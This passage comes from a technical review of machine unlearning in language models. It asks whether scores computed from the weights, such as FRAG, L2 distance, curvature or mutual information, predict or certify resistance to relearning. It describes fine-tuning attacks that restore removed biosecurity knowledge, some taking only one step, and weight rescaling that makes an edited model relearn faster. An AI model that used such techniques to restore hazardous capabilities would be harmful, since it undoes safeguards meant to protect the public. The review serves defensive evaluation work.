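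One case doesn't show that rank predicts resistance to relearning, though it seems reasonable to distrust an edit this simple. A high rank doesn't guarantee effective unlearning, since the Gaussian noise that Chen and colleagues added to the Qwen model has full rank and removed almost nothing. Rank also depends on how the developer trained the edit. Some developers train a small add-on matrix of, say, rank 16 instead of the full weights, so the change has rank 16 or less regardless of its effect on the model's knowledge.

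An edit's rank also doesn't determine whether it acts on dominant or minor components of the activations. A rank-one change adds s·u(v · x) to a layer's output, where x is the input, u and v are fixed directions, and s is the size of the change. Its effect depends on how strongly the input lies along v. Xiao and colleagues' theory predicts that relearning will reverse the edit quickly if v is a dominant component of the activations and slowly if v is a minor one. Two edits of the same rank could therefore differ considerably in how well they resist relearning.

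### Curvature and the size of a training step

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along different directions. A large eigenvalue limits the learning rate, because a step that is too long overshoots the minimum along that direction and increases the loss.

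Take a loss with two weights, ½(λ₁a² + λ₂b²). The eigenvalues are λ₁ and λ₂. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − ηλ₁ and b by 1 − ηλ₂, so training diverges if η is above 2 divided by the larger eigenvalue. The last column gives the number of steps that bring both weights to within 1% of their starting distance from zero, when η is 1 divided by the larger eigenvalue:

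| λ₁ | λ₂ | Diverges above | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 44 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 459 |

Training is slow here when the steep direction forces a small learning rate and the weights still have far to go in the flat one. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, called the *condition number*, captures this. High curvature alone doesn't slow training, since a loss with curvature 100 in both directions takes one step to minimize.

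The Hessian of a language model is far too large to write out, but Rosati and colleagues show that the weight matrices give some information about it. A chain of three weights shows why. If the output is w₃w₂w₁x, its second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₃ is w₂x. Making the middle weight a thousand times larger makes that curvature a thousand times larger. For matrices, when a block of the Hessian is a product A·W·C that contains the weight matrix W, their bound is

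σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other factors, and the cosines measure how closely the factors align. A weight matrix with a very large singular value forces high curvature somewhere, unless the factors are nearly at right angles, which makes the cosines close to zero and the bound too weak to be useful. Small singular values don't show that the loss is flat.

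Rosati and colleagues tested this with an intervention called SpecDef, which multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices and inserts extra layers to keep the outputs the same. They applied it to a Llama model after unlearning with ELM. Without SpecDef, the model relearned the biosecurity answers within about 120 steps at the lowest learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, training broke down in every run at every learning rate they tried.

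Singular values can be computed from the weights and can affect fine-tuning enormously, but this doesn't show that they would rank ordinary unlearned models by resistance to relearning. Rosati and colleagues raise the singular values far beyond anything that NPO or RMU would produce, and they don't compare the singular values of their baseline models with the number of steps those models withstood. More moderate increases can help an attacker. With the Muon optimiser at its highest tested rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average number of steps withstood from 316 to 140, though the three runs varied widely. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker can undo this kind of defence.

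### Relearning convergence delay and the condition number

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* connects the condition number to unlearning directly. The delay in its title measures how much error remains over the whole course of relearning:

delay = sum over all steps t of (error after t steps − error of a fully trained model)

The delay grows with how long a model keeps making mistakes before it relearns. Measuring it requires running the attack, so the delay is an outcome to predict from the weights.

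The attack-free part is a bound on the delay. Let κ be the condition number on the forget set, and let E be the amount by which the unlearned model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Then

0 ≤ delay ≤ κ · E

The reasoning is short if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. With a learning rate of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, each step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining excess. The total is then at most E(1 + (1 − 1/κ) + (1 − 1/κ)² + …) = κE.

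The bound is looser for some starting points than for others. In the last row of the two-weight table, κ is 100. If both weights start at 1, E is 50.5 and the bound is 5,050, but the actual delay is about 75, because the first step removes nearly all of the excess. If only the flat weight starts at 1, the bound is 50 and the actual delay is about 25. The two cases have the same condition number and differ only in whether some of the missing knowledge lies along the steep direction.

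*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes a related objection to earlier work on immunisation, which tries to train models that resist harmful fine-tuning. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) based a theory of immunisation for linear models on the condition number and designed a training penalty to control it, with promising results on deeper networks too. But the underlying convergence result is an upper bound, like the ones for distance, so a high condition number permits slow training but doesn't guarantee it. A low one does guarantee fast training if the assumptions hold, so the condition number could be more reliable for detecting weak edits than for confirming strong ones.

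The assumptions don't hold for language models. The Hessian of a large network typically has many eigenvalues near zero and some negative ones, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest is either enormous or meaningless.

The experiments on relearning convergence delay used image models and measured the delay itself. With plain gradient descent, the proposed method, which adds noise and weight decay, usually produced a long delay and preserved accuracy. The methods ranked in much the same order at three step sizes. Image generators required the Adam optimiser instead. With Adam, adding noise and gradient ascent to SalUn lowered the delay from 530 to 507, so the model meant to be more resistant relearned faster. The researchers attribute this to the way Adam trains.

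### The case for a flat loss

Some researchers argue that flatness protects an edit. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adapt sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. They treat relearning as a small change δ that an attacker adds to the weights, and they train the model against the worst such change:

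minimise over θ: [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λℓ_r(θ)

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten, ℓ_r is the loss on retained data, λ sets the balance between them, and ρ limits how far the attacker can move the weights. Finding the worst δ exactly would be too expensive. SAM takes one step of length ρ along the gradient, which makes the first term approximately

ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

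So the method trains the model both to forget and to have a small forget gradient, so that an attacker has only a shallow slope to follow. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses the same idea to keep removed hallucinations from returning in models that handle both images and text.

Wang and colleagues compared SAM with ILU under a short relearning attack, one pass over 60 examples from the forget set. These are accuracies on WMDP's biosecurity questions, which the original model answers correctly 64% of the time:

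| Edit | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48% | 63% |
| NPO + ILU | 44% | 50% |
| NPO + SAM | 44% | 46% |
| RMU | 32% | 64% |
| RMU + ILU | 32% | 46% |
| RMU + SAM | 34% | 40% |

SAM did best with both methods, but it has done less well under other attacks. Xiao and colleagues found that its gains were inconsistent in the held-out test and often came with some loss of utility. In Rosati and colleagues' step counts, at five times the lowest learning rate, NPO with SAM reached the threshold after 73 steps and plain NPO after 66. At eight times the lowest rate, both took 46 steps.

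The length of the attack probably explains some of the disagreement. SAM prepares the model for changes no larger than ρ. One pass over 60 examples may stay within that distance, while an attack of several hundred steps can go well beyond it. The two studies also used different base models, which could be another reason.

None of these comparisons tests whether flatness predicts resistance to relearning. A test would measure ‖∇ℓ_f‖ or the curvature in a varied set of unlearned models and compare the values with how much each model relearned. Both measurements need forget data and backward passes. The gradient of NPO also shrinks as forgetting proceeds, so a small gradient may partly reflect the choice of loss.

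### Safety basins

Research on harmful fine-tuning comes closer to an attack-free flatness score. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) perturbs a model's weights and records how safe the perturbed copies are. Popular open models turned out to sit in a *safety basin*, a region where they stay about equally safe. Its VISAGE score probes this region to estimate how risky it is to fine-tune the model. *AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition. Choose two random directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1, and let S be the rate at which harmful requests succeed. The basin is the set of pairs (α, β), within chosen limits, for which

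S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂) ≤ a chosen threshold

This needs many perturbed copies and a set of test prompts, but no training.

It may not work for unlearning, for two reasons. First, random directions rarely resemble the one an attacker takes. With eight billion weights, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.00001, so a model could have a wide basin in random directions and a steep drop along the gradient. SAM avoids this problem by following the gradient. Second, the basin may be specific to refusals. The same researchers found a very different landscape when they measured knowledge of maths, history and policy, which is the kind of knowledge an unlearned model is supposed to have lost.

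### Does a sharp loss protect, or a flat one?

Fan and colleagues recommend a flat loss, and Rosati and colleagues say that flattening it is unlikely to help, because a flatter loss lets the attacker train with a larger learning rate. Each can be right about a different attacker. Take a single weight that is 1 away from the value that would restore the knowledge, with a loss of ½λw²:

| Curvature λ | Distance left after 100 steps at rate 0.001 | Steps needed at rate 1/λ |
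|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 1 |
| 2,500 | training diverges | 1 |

At a fixed learning rate, the model resists relearning when the loss is flat, relearns when it is steeper, and training breaks down when it is steepest. This would explain why a very large SpecDef multiplier stops training while a moderate one can speed it up. An attacker who tunes the learning rate needs one step in all three cases.

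With more than one weight, curvature can slow even a well-tuned attack, as the two-weight table shows. The attack is slowest when the loss is flat along the directions that restore the knowledge and steep along another direction, because the steep direction keeps the learning rate low. This is also consistent with Xiao and colleagues' account of minor components. Their recovery formula has the same form as gradient descent on a quadratic loss, with cσ² in place of the learning rate times the curvature, so changes to minor components are changes along flat directions. But a steep direction elsewhere slows all training, including harmless training, a drawback that Rosati and colleagues acknowledge in SpecDef.

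The largest eigenvalue or the average flatness would not capture this distinction. A more promising score would compare the curvature along the edit with the largest curvature in the model. It would need forget data and gradients, and it would still depend on the optimiser. For example, AdamW's rescaling of gradients stops a steep direction from slowing learning along a flat one if the two belong to different weights, as a and b do in the two-weight example.

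## Can any score computed at release guarantee slow recovery?

A predictor only has to be right on average for models similar to those it was tested on. Someone about to publish a model's weights may want a stronger guarantee, for example that nobody can restore the removed knowledge in fewer than 1,000 training steps. Such a guarantee, called a *certificate*, must hold for every model in a stated class and every attack in a stated set.

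Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define this formally. Let τ(θ, A) be the number of updates that attack A needs, starting from the released weights θ, to bring the loss on its training data down to a chosen level. An attack here means a full procedure, including which weights it trains, the optimiser, the step sizes and the sampling of data. Let γ(θ) be a score computed at release. A certificate is a function B for which

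B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ, A) for every model in the class and every attack in the set

B converts the score into a guaranteed number of steps. A guarantee of one step is useless, because any model that hasn't already recovered needs at least one. A certificate can cover a single attack, but a developer would get little reassurance from it, because relearning results change so much with the learning rate and optimiser.

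Some unlearning papers use "certificate" for guarantees about something other than recovery time. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) certifies an edited model's distance from one specified retrained model, which doesn't guarantee slow recovery. Its method so far suits only moderately sized trainable parts of a network.

Another kind of certificate is a set of pass marks. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tried a set that limited the damage to retained facts and also tested the model after it had relearned the forgotten facts. Only 3 of 820 candidate models passed, but the retrained model itself passed in only 1 of 45 experimental settings. The pass marks were too strict for the task, since even the model before unlearning met the limit for retained facts in only 4 settings.

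### Different weights, same outputs

One obstacle to a certificate is that two models can compute the same function and still learn at different speeds. In the two-weight network that illustrated a loss barrier, f(x) = a·b·x, changing (a, b) from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves every output the same because the product is still 1. This *function-preserving rescaling* moves the weights a distance of √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9.

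Now train both versions to return 2 for an input of 1, with loss ½(ab − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.01:

| a, b | Output | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.02 |
| 10, 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −10 | 2.00 |

The rescaled version reaches the target in one step, while the other needs more than 100 steps to get within 1% of it. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so b changes quickly when a is large.

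Much of this gap comes from the learning rate. At a rate of 0.4, the version with equal weights reaches 1.96 in one step. In a large network, though, rescaling can make some weights train faster and others slower, which a single learning rate can't reproduce.

Rescaling is also a problem for the predictors themselves. L2 distance rises from 0 to 9 in this example although the model has forgotten nothing. FRAG is vulnerable too, because it is built on squared weight changes. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight, all equal to 1. Forget text activates the first unit four times as strongly as retain text does, and for the second unit it is the other way round. These are the scores for three changes to the network:

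| Change | Outputs | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the first unit | changed | +0.94 |
| Rescale the first unit's weights to 0.1 and 10 | unchanged | +0.67 |
| Rescale the second unit's weights to 0.1 and 10 | unchanged | −0.67 |

A developer could therefore change FRAG a great deal without changing the model's behavior. A test of forgetting would catch a model that had unlearned nothing, but not an RMU model that had already passed the test before a rescaling raised its score.

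One remedy would be to convert both models to a standard form before comparing them, for instance by rescaling paired weights to equal size. In the two-weight example, this would turn (10, 0.1) back into (1, 1) and bring the distance back to zero. For real networks, the standard form would also have to handle other weight changes that preserve the function, such as swapping two hidden units.

### What zero information does not guarantee

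If a score is the same for all equivalent versions of a model, a different problem arises. Its certificate must give the same number of steps for each version, and that number has to be true of the fastest one. Rosati and colleagues prove this ceiling:

guaranteed steps ≤ recovery time of the fastest equivalent version

Rescaling a model leaves its outputs unchanged, so a score calculated only from those outputs cannot guarantee slower recovery than that of the fastest rescaled version. If the attacker can rescale the model first, every score has the same limit, set by the fastest version the attacker can reach. A guarantee could still be useful if every version were slow to recover.

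Rosati and colleagues apply this to mutual information, the quantity in Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal. They construct a model that does not recover slowly, even though its weights contain no information about the harmful training data and its internal representation contains none about the correct answers.

A model's input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is X itself. The model returns aX, and its developer releases it with a = 0. It then returns 0 for every input, so its output contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 gives a = 1, which makes the model always right. The same example works when the developer has filtered out all the harmful data, because a can keep its starting value of zero while other weights learn the useful tasks.

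A certificate based on mutual information alone therefore cannot guarantee that recovery takes more than one step if it covers this model and this attack. Recovery can also fail entirely at the same level of mutual information. If the model returns abX, the weights (0, 1) and (0, 0) both give zero for every input. From (0, 1), one step leads to (1, 1) and perfect accuracy. From (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so plain gradient descent never moves, though a small random change to both weights would usually let training start.

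The order of training can also change recovery time without changing the information in the weights. In another construction, a model with a single weight, initially zero, learns one harmful label of +1 or −1, then trains on harmless examples that pull the weight back towards zero. The weight's sign still reveals the label however small the weight gets, but the model takes longer to relearn the closer the weight is to zero. In tests on a language model with 160 million parameters, recovery was generally faster when the target data came later in training, which fits this result.

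These proofs show that mutual information alone can't guarantee slow recovery. They don't show that every score based on weights must fail, or that removing information is useless. For example, a score that also measured gradients might distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 0).

The proofs also concern attacks that teach the model the answers. If neither the weights nor the attack's training data contain any information about a set of facts, the attacked model can't contain any either, however long the training lasts. Zero mutual information between the weights and an unguessable birthday would therefore guarantee that nobody could recover the birthday by fine-tuning on unrelated retain data. It is difficult to establish that the mutual information is zero, because it depends on how the weights would have varied with different data.

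Rosati and colleagues also tested rescaling on a model after unlearning. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles by topic, then made it unlearn the distinction between world news and business. The model relearned the distinction in 280 steps, while a rescaled copy with the same outputs needed only 25.

That comparison used one random seed. The attack tried three learning rates on each copy, and the highest worked best for both, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the gap. A BERT-Tiny that had never learned the news topics took about 75 steps. The unlearned model looked more resistant than this model before rescaling and less resistant after it, although the comparison model was not rescaled.

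### The dispute over data filtering

The most contested result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested much larger language models, with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The paper reported that these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

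Rosati and colleagues took the most heavily filtered of these models and the unfiltered one, and made a rescaled copy of each. They rescaled the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered model to learn more slowly, leaving the outputs of both unchanged. They then fine-tuned all four versions on 1,172 of WMDP's biosecurity questions and tested them on 100 others. These are averages over three seeds, except the last column, which gives medians:

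| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

With its original weights, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model removed this advantage on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model reversed it, so the model that had seen all the data looked more resistant.

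In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original findings on resistance are artefacts of how the weights happened to represent the model. In their later discussion, they limit this conclusion to these runs and this training budget. That limit is justified because all twelve runs used plain SGD with one learning rate and stopped after 293 updates.

The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model. By the argument about the fastest version, both models should be judged after rescaling them to learn as fast as possible. If the unfiltered model could be sped up too, the advantage of filtering might return. Some of that advantage remained on the held-out questions, where rescaling reduced the filtered model's deficit from about 15 percentage points to 6, though the remaining 6 points are uncertain with 100 questions and three seeds.

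The two studies also trained on different material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific text and then tested what the models had learned from it. Rosati and colleagues trained directly on multiple-choice questions, which can teach a model how to take the test as well as biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, slightly more than the filtered model's 45.3% before rescaling. To avoid such shortcuts, they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone and ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side.

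The newer experiment shows that rescaling, which the original attacks did not include, can change which of two models seems more resistant. But it doesn't repeat the test behind the claim of 10,000 steps. A better test would repeat the long scientific-text attack on several rescaled copies of each model, with the learning rate tuned for each copy.

O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Later work still treats filtering as the more durable approach. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text a filtered model must train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. They picked the fastest learning rate and schedule for each model, which removes some of the differences that rescaling can cause. Models with about a billion parameters needed about 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 0.15 million when RMU was applied after filtering.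 When they also pushed the model away from medical text throughout pretraining, it needed 2.09 million. The 0.10 million for filtering alone is far below the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different subjects, models and definitions of recovery.

### Choosing an edit for its score

Even a good predictor may stop working once developers use it to design their edits. A correlation between FRAG and resistance among edits that people made for other reasons doesn't show that raising FRAG on purpose will raise resistance.

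Chen and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They report a rank correlation of −0.78 between FRAG and ΔES across 30 models under the combined attack. Six of those models came from FRP, which they built on the same principle as the score, so they also calculated the correlation for the other 24. It was −0.74, compared with −0.10 for L2 distance.

The scores Chen and colleagues publish for those 24 models don't reproduce the correlation they report for FRAG. The scores give −0.10 for L2 distance, exactly as reported, but only about −0.30 for FRAG. Several dense edits have the same published score, but rounding isn't enough to explain the gap, because breaking those ties in the most favourable way only brings the correlation to −0.38. Chen and colleagues may have used a different version of the score for the correlation, since one of their tables describes its importance measure without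 the division by retain activation. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the evidence for FRAG on edits its designers didn't build is weaker than it appears.

In the experiments with FRP, a developer who chose the model with the highest FRAG score would have released the most damaged one. Pruning more of the MLP weights made the model more resistant but much less useful, while FRAG rose steadily from 1.5% to 2.4%. Between 1.5% and 3% pruning, FRAG rose from 1.8% to 2.1% and ΔES hardly changed, while utility fell from 0.477 to 0.408.

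FRAG can also be higher for the less resistant of two FRP edits. On the three-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three forget sets, one setting of FRP had a FRAG of 3.7% and regained 0.102 under the combined attack, while another had a FRAG of 3.5% and regained 0.079. The first setting preserved more utility, so it may still have been the better choice.

These were ordinary pruning experiments that didn't search directly for a high FRAG. A direct search could give worse results, because the score doesn't depend on the size of an edit and can change even when the outputs don't. Exploiting these properties might be an easier way to raise the score than removing knowledge. A fair test would let developers optimise for FRAG while holding utility and initial forgetting fixed, then attack the resulting models with methods that were not used in the design.

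Theoretical targets have the same weakness. For example, *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* proposes a method to slow relearning by gradient descent, but the method gave image generators no clear advantage against relearning with Adam.

### Limiting progress throughout the attack

Slowing training is not enough for a certificate either. In an earlier paper, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of defences that slow convergence, with effort that grows linearly with the size of the model.

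A certificate would need a limit on how much progress each step of an attack can make. Suppose that no allowed step can reduce the loss by more than d. Getting from a starting loss of L to a target of ε then takes at least

(L − ε) / d steps

If the loss starts at 3, the target is 0.5 and each step can lower the loss by at most d = 0.001, recovery takes at least 2,500 steps. But that limit has to hold at every point that any allowed attack might reach. Measuring progress at the released weights isn't enough, because the loss can fall faster later in training.

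The model that returns abX shows how large the error can be. If a and b both start at 0.01 and are trained towards ab = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises ab from 0.0001 to 0.000121. Training reaches ab = 0.9 in about 60 steps, but at the pace of the first step it would take more than 40,000. Training speeds up because each weight grows faster as the other gets larger.

According to Rosati and colleagues, a real certificate would need limits on the step size and on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. It would also need to account for how that response changes during training and for effects that a linear approximation misses. Their own theorem about gradients gives only an upper limit on recovery time, like the bounds based on distance and the condition number, so it can't show that a model is resistant.

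A certificate must also limit the attacks it covers. Someone with enough money can train a new model on the removed material, whatever the developer did to the old one. No certificate can guarantee that recovery will cost more than training that new model, so a realistic certificate would have to specify the attacker's budget, including any work done before fine-tuning starts.

Some training methods, such as natural gradient descent, are designed so that rescaling the weights doesn't affect their progress. A certificate for attacks that use these methods would avoid the problem of choosing among equivalent versions of a model. Rosati and colleagues leave open whether such a certificate is possible, and it would still have to cover the ordinary optimisers that most attackers use.

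## What is saved by predicting instead of attacking, and what is lost?

A predictor that guarantees nothing can still be useful if it is much faster than an attack. Chen and colleagues timed FRAG on a single A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory. It took 25 seconds for a model with one billion parameters, a minute for three billion and about four minutes for 14 billion. Their shortest relearning attack, one pass over retain data, took about 30 minutes at one billion parameters and over an hour at 14 billion. They report that FRAG is about 60 times faster for the small model and at least 15 times faster for the large one, though their timings work out to 72 times for the small model.

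### Time per model

Predicting probably saves less than a factor of 72 in time compared with a single attack. A developer has to test forgetting and utility before the score means anything, and FRAG's 25 seconds don't include that test. The attack's 30 minutes probably do include a test afterwards. One pass over TOFU's retain set takes about 113 steps, so training would fill the 30 minutes only if each step took 16 seconds, which would be very slow for such a small model. If a test takes five minutes, testing and scoring a model takes 5.4 minutes, while testing and attacking it takes 35, so the saving falls from 72 times to about six.

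The comparison may understate the saving for the 14-billion-parameter model. The weights, gradients and optimiser data for attacking that model would fill about 84 GB, so the attack probably needed at least two of Chen and colleagues' four cards. FRAG also takes less compute per edit when a developer scores many edits of the same model. Its importance scores depend only on the original model and the sample text, so the forward passes need to run only once.

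The time saved grows quickly with the number of attacks. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tests each unlearned model under nine settings, six with forget data and three with unrelated instructions, and runs each setting three times. At half an hour each, these 27 runs would take 13.5 hours. Hossain and colleagues' search uses 320 runs per model for eight of their nine attacks, which would take 160 hours at the same rate. They don't tune the ninth because a single run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

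Attacks can also be much shorter than half an hour. Che and colleagues found that a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions by more than 25 percentage points for six of their eight unlearning methods. A training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so this attack takes about as much as running 192 texts through the model, compared with 256 for FRAG. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes a result in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities. A developer can therefore catch some weak edits with about the compute needed for a FRAG score plus one more test of the model, though resisting a single step is very little evidence that the model will resist a longer attack.

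An attack also provides information that a score leaves out. FRAG gives the three-billion-parameter RMU model a low score, which is right for the combined attack. But a developer has to run the attacks to learn that this model holds up well when the attacker has only retain data. That could matter to a company that keeps the forget set secret and lets customers fine-tune the model on its own servers.

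### What each predictor needs

Of the predictors below, only FRAG has a published running time. The other costs are rough descriptions of the work involved.

| Predictor | Needs | Cost | Tested on | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | Two checkpoints | Reading both files | Image classifiers, TOFU, WMDP | Rates random noise as resistant |
| Stable rank | Two checkpoints | One decomposition per matrix | No ranking of models | Depends on how the developer trained the edit |
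| Loss barrier | Two checkpoints, sample text | Forward passes for several blends | Image classifiers, TOFU | Zero for 42 of 46 TOFU models |
| FRAG | Two checkpoints, forget and retain text | 25 seconds at one billion parameters | TOFU, WMDP | Barely separates dense edits; changes under rescaling |
| FRAG with gradients | The same, plus gradients | Forward and backward passes | 15 TOFU models | Two of four versions rank models backwards |
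| Size of the forget gradient | Unlearned model, forget text, gradients | Forward and backward passes | No ranking of models | May reflect the choice of loss |
| Angle to later training | Two checkpoints, the model after fine-tuning | A fine-tuning run | Two edits | Needs the attack it should replace |

Using gradients did not improve FRAG's reported results. Chen and colleagues replaced its importance measure with four others that need backward passes, and used each version to rank 15 TOFU models with a billion parameters each. With Fisher information and with an estimate of each weight's influence, ρ was +0.57 and +0.25, so models with higher scores tended to relearn more. A version based on the Hessian reached −0.79, and one that multiplies each weight by its average gradient reached −0.84. They report −0.92 for the original version, which needs only forward passes. But the scores they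 publish for these 15 models give only about −0.66, so it isn't clear that the version needing the least compute is also the best.

### Checks before scoring

Before scoring an edit, a developer can use the *unlearning score* of Che and colleagues to check forgetting and utility together:

(drop in accuracy on forgotten material − drop in utility) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means that accuracy fell to the level of guessing with no loss of utility, and an unedited model scores 0. RMU cut accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and utility from 0.65 to 0.59, so its score is (0.44 − 0.06)/0.45, or 0.84. TAR cut accuracy by almost as much but cut utility by 0.38, so its score is 0.09. TAR was the most resistant to fine-tuning of the methods tested, but this check would have eliminated it before anyone attacked it.

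A developer who tested TAR's utility only with multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the damage. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 64% to 54%, but its score on MT-Bench, which tests longer written answers, fell from 0.78 to 0.12. Separate limits for forgetting and utility are also safer than one combined score, because the combined score is 0.5 both for a model that keeps half its hazardous knowledge and loses no utility, and for one that forgets everything but is badly damaged.

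Of the five edits that Chen and colleagues count as healthy, only RMU and Selective Pruning pass the 20% utility rule when the task is to remove 10% of TOFU from the billion-parameter model. RMU looks better on both ordinary tests, but it regained more than four times as much as Selective Pruning under the combined attack. FRAG and L2 distance both rank the two edits correctly. This is a good case for using a predictor, since the ordinary tests put the two edits in the wrong order.

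Their Qwen results show that without a check on forgetting, an edit can have a high FRAG even if it leaves much of the targeted knowledge in place. FRP has the highest FRAG, and its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions did not rise under attack. But the edited model still answered 42.9% of them correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original and 25% for guessing, so it kept more than half of the original's advantage over guessing. Selective Pruning has the second-highest FRAG and kept about 80% of that advantage. Stable accuracy under attack is therefore weak evidence for either edit.

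The developer should also check that the edit resembles the ones the score was tested on. The main correlations for FRAG cover three dense methods and two pruning methods, but not methods such as UNDO, which overwrites part of every weight and then retrains the model. Such an edit is dense, so it might get a FRAG near zero even if it resists relearning well.

The retrained model would be a good test of this because it also differs from the original by a small change spread over many weights, yet it is the most resistant model on TOFU. Chen and colleagues publish its L2 distance but not its FRAG, which would take less than a minute to compute. If its FRAG is near zero, anyone using the score would classify the standard for true removal as fragile.

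### Screening a hundred edits

Suppose a developer has 100 edited versions of a billion-parameter model that all pass these checks, and each attack takes half an hour:

| Plan | Time |
|---|---|
| Score all 100 with FRAG | 42 minutes |
| Run one attack on each | 50 hours |
| Run eight attacks on each | 400 hours |
| Score all 100, then run eight attacks on the best ten | 41 hours |

Screening with FRAG cuts the work by about 90%, but picking ten edits at random would save just as much, because 40 of the remaining 41 hours go on attacks. FRAG is only worth using here if it picks better edits than chance would, and its speed hardly matters. A screen that took three minutes per model would bring the total to 45 hours, which would be worthwhile if it were more accurate than FRAG. A very short attack might be possible in that time. The developer could also run one full attack on every edit and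 the other seven on the ten that did best, which would take 85 hours.

Half an hour per attack is an optimistic estimate. Chen and colleagues tried 18 distinct settings to find their eight effective attacks, and four of those eight train for two to ten passes over the data. The eight attacks need 24 passes in total, so if time grows in proportion to passes, attacking the ten finalists would take about 120 hours. Saving copies of the model during the longest run could replace some of the shorter runs.

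### How screening can lose the best edit

A strong rank correlation doesn't guarantee that the best edit gets through. Suppose a score puts the most resistant of 100 edits last and ranks the other 99 in the right order. The best edit is 99 places off and each of the others is one place off, so the sum of squared differences is 99² + 99 = 9,900. With the signs set so that a perfect predictor scores +1, the correlation is

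1 − 6 × 9,900 / (100 × 9,999) ≈ 0.94

The score looks excellent by this measure, but the developer throws away the best edit.

That is an extreme case. For a more typical one, assume that scores and true resistance follow a joint bell-shaped (bivariate normal) distribution, and that the developer keeps the ten highest scores out of 100:

| Rank correlation | Chance that the best edit is among the ten |
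|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.3 | about 30% |
| 0.5 | about 50% |
| 0.78 | about 84% |

The last row uses the correlation that Chen and colleagues report for FRAG across all 30 models. The second row uses the approximate correlation in their published scores when FRP is left out. These correlations may not hold for the developer's own hundred edits. Much of FRAG's reported success comes from separating pruned models from dense ones, so its correlation could be much weaker if all the candidates are versions of NPO.

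Rejecting the best edit matters little if one of the ten kept edits is nearly as good. The developer can check this by attacking a random sample of the rejected edits. Testing ten of the 90 with the strongest available attack would take five hours. If two of them relearn less than the best kept edit, the developer can estimate that about 18 of the 90 do, and the screen is working badly. The difference in ΔES between those two and the best kept edit shows how much resistance the developer would have given up. The sample also roughly shows how well the score ranks these candidates.

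The developer learns less if none of the ten beats the best edit kept. They can then be 95% confident only that fewer than 23 of the rejected edits are better. If exactly one rejected edit is better, a sample of ten will miss it 89% of the time.

### The cost of a false "resistant"

How far to trust a score depends on the consequences of wrongly rating a weak edit as resistant. During hyperparameter tuning, such an error wastes only a few hours of attacks, provided the developer attacks the finalists. The bigger danger is that tuning for a high FRAG selects damaged models, as it would have among the FRP edits. Chen and colleagues chose FRP's main setting without using FRAG, picking the smallest amount of pruning that brought ES close to the retrained model's level while keeping utility above 0.4. They advise against pruning further once the model has forgotten enough.

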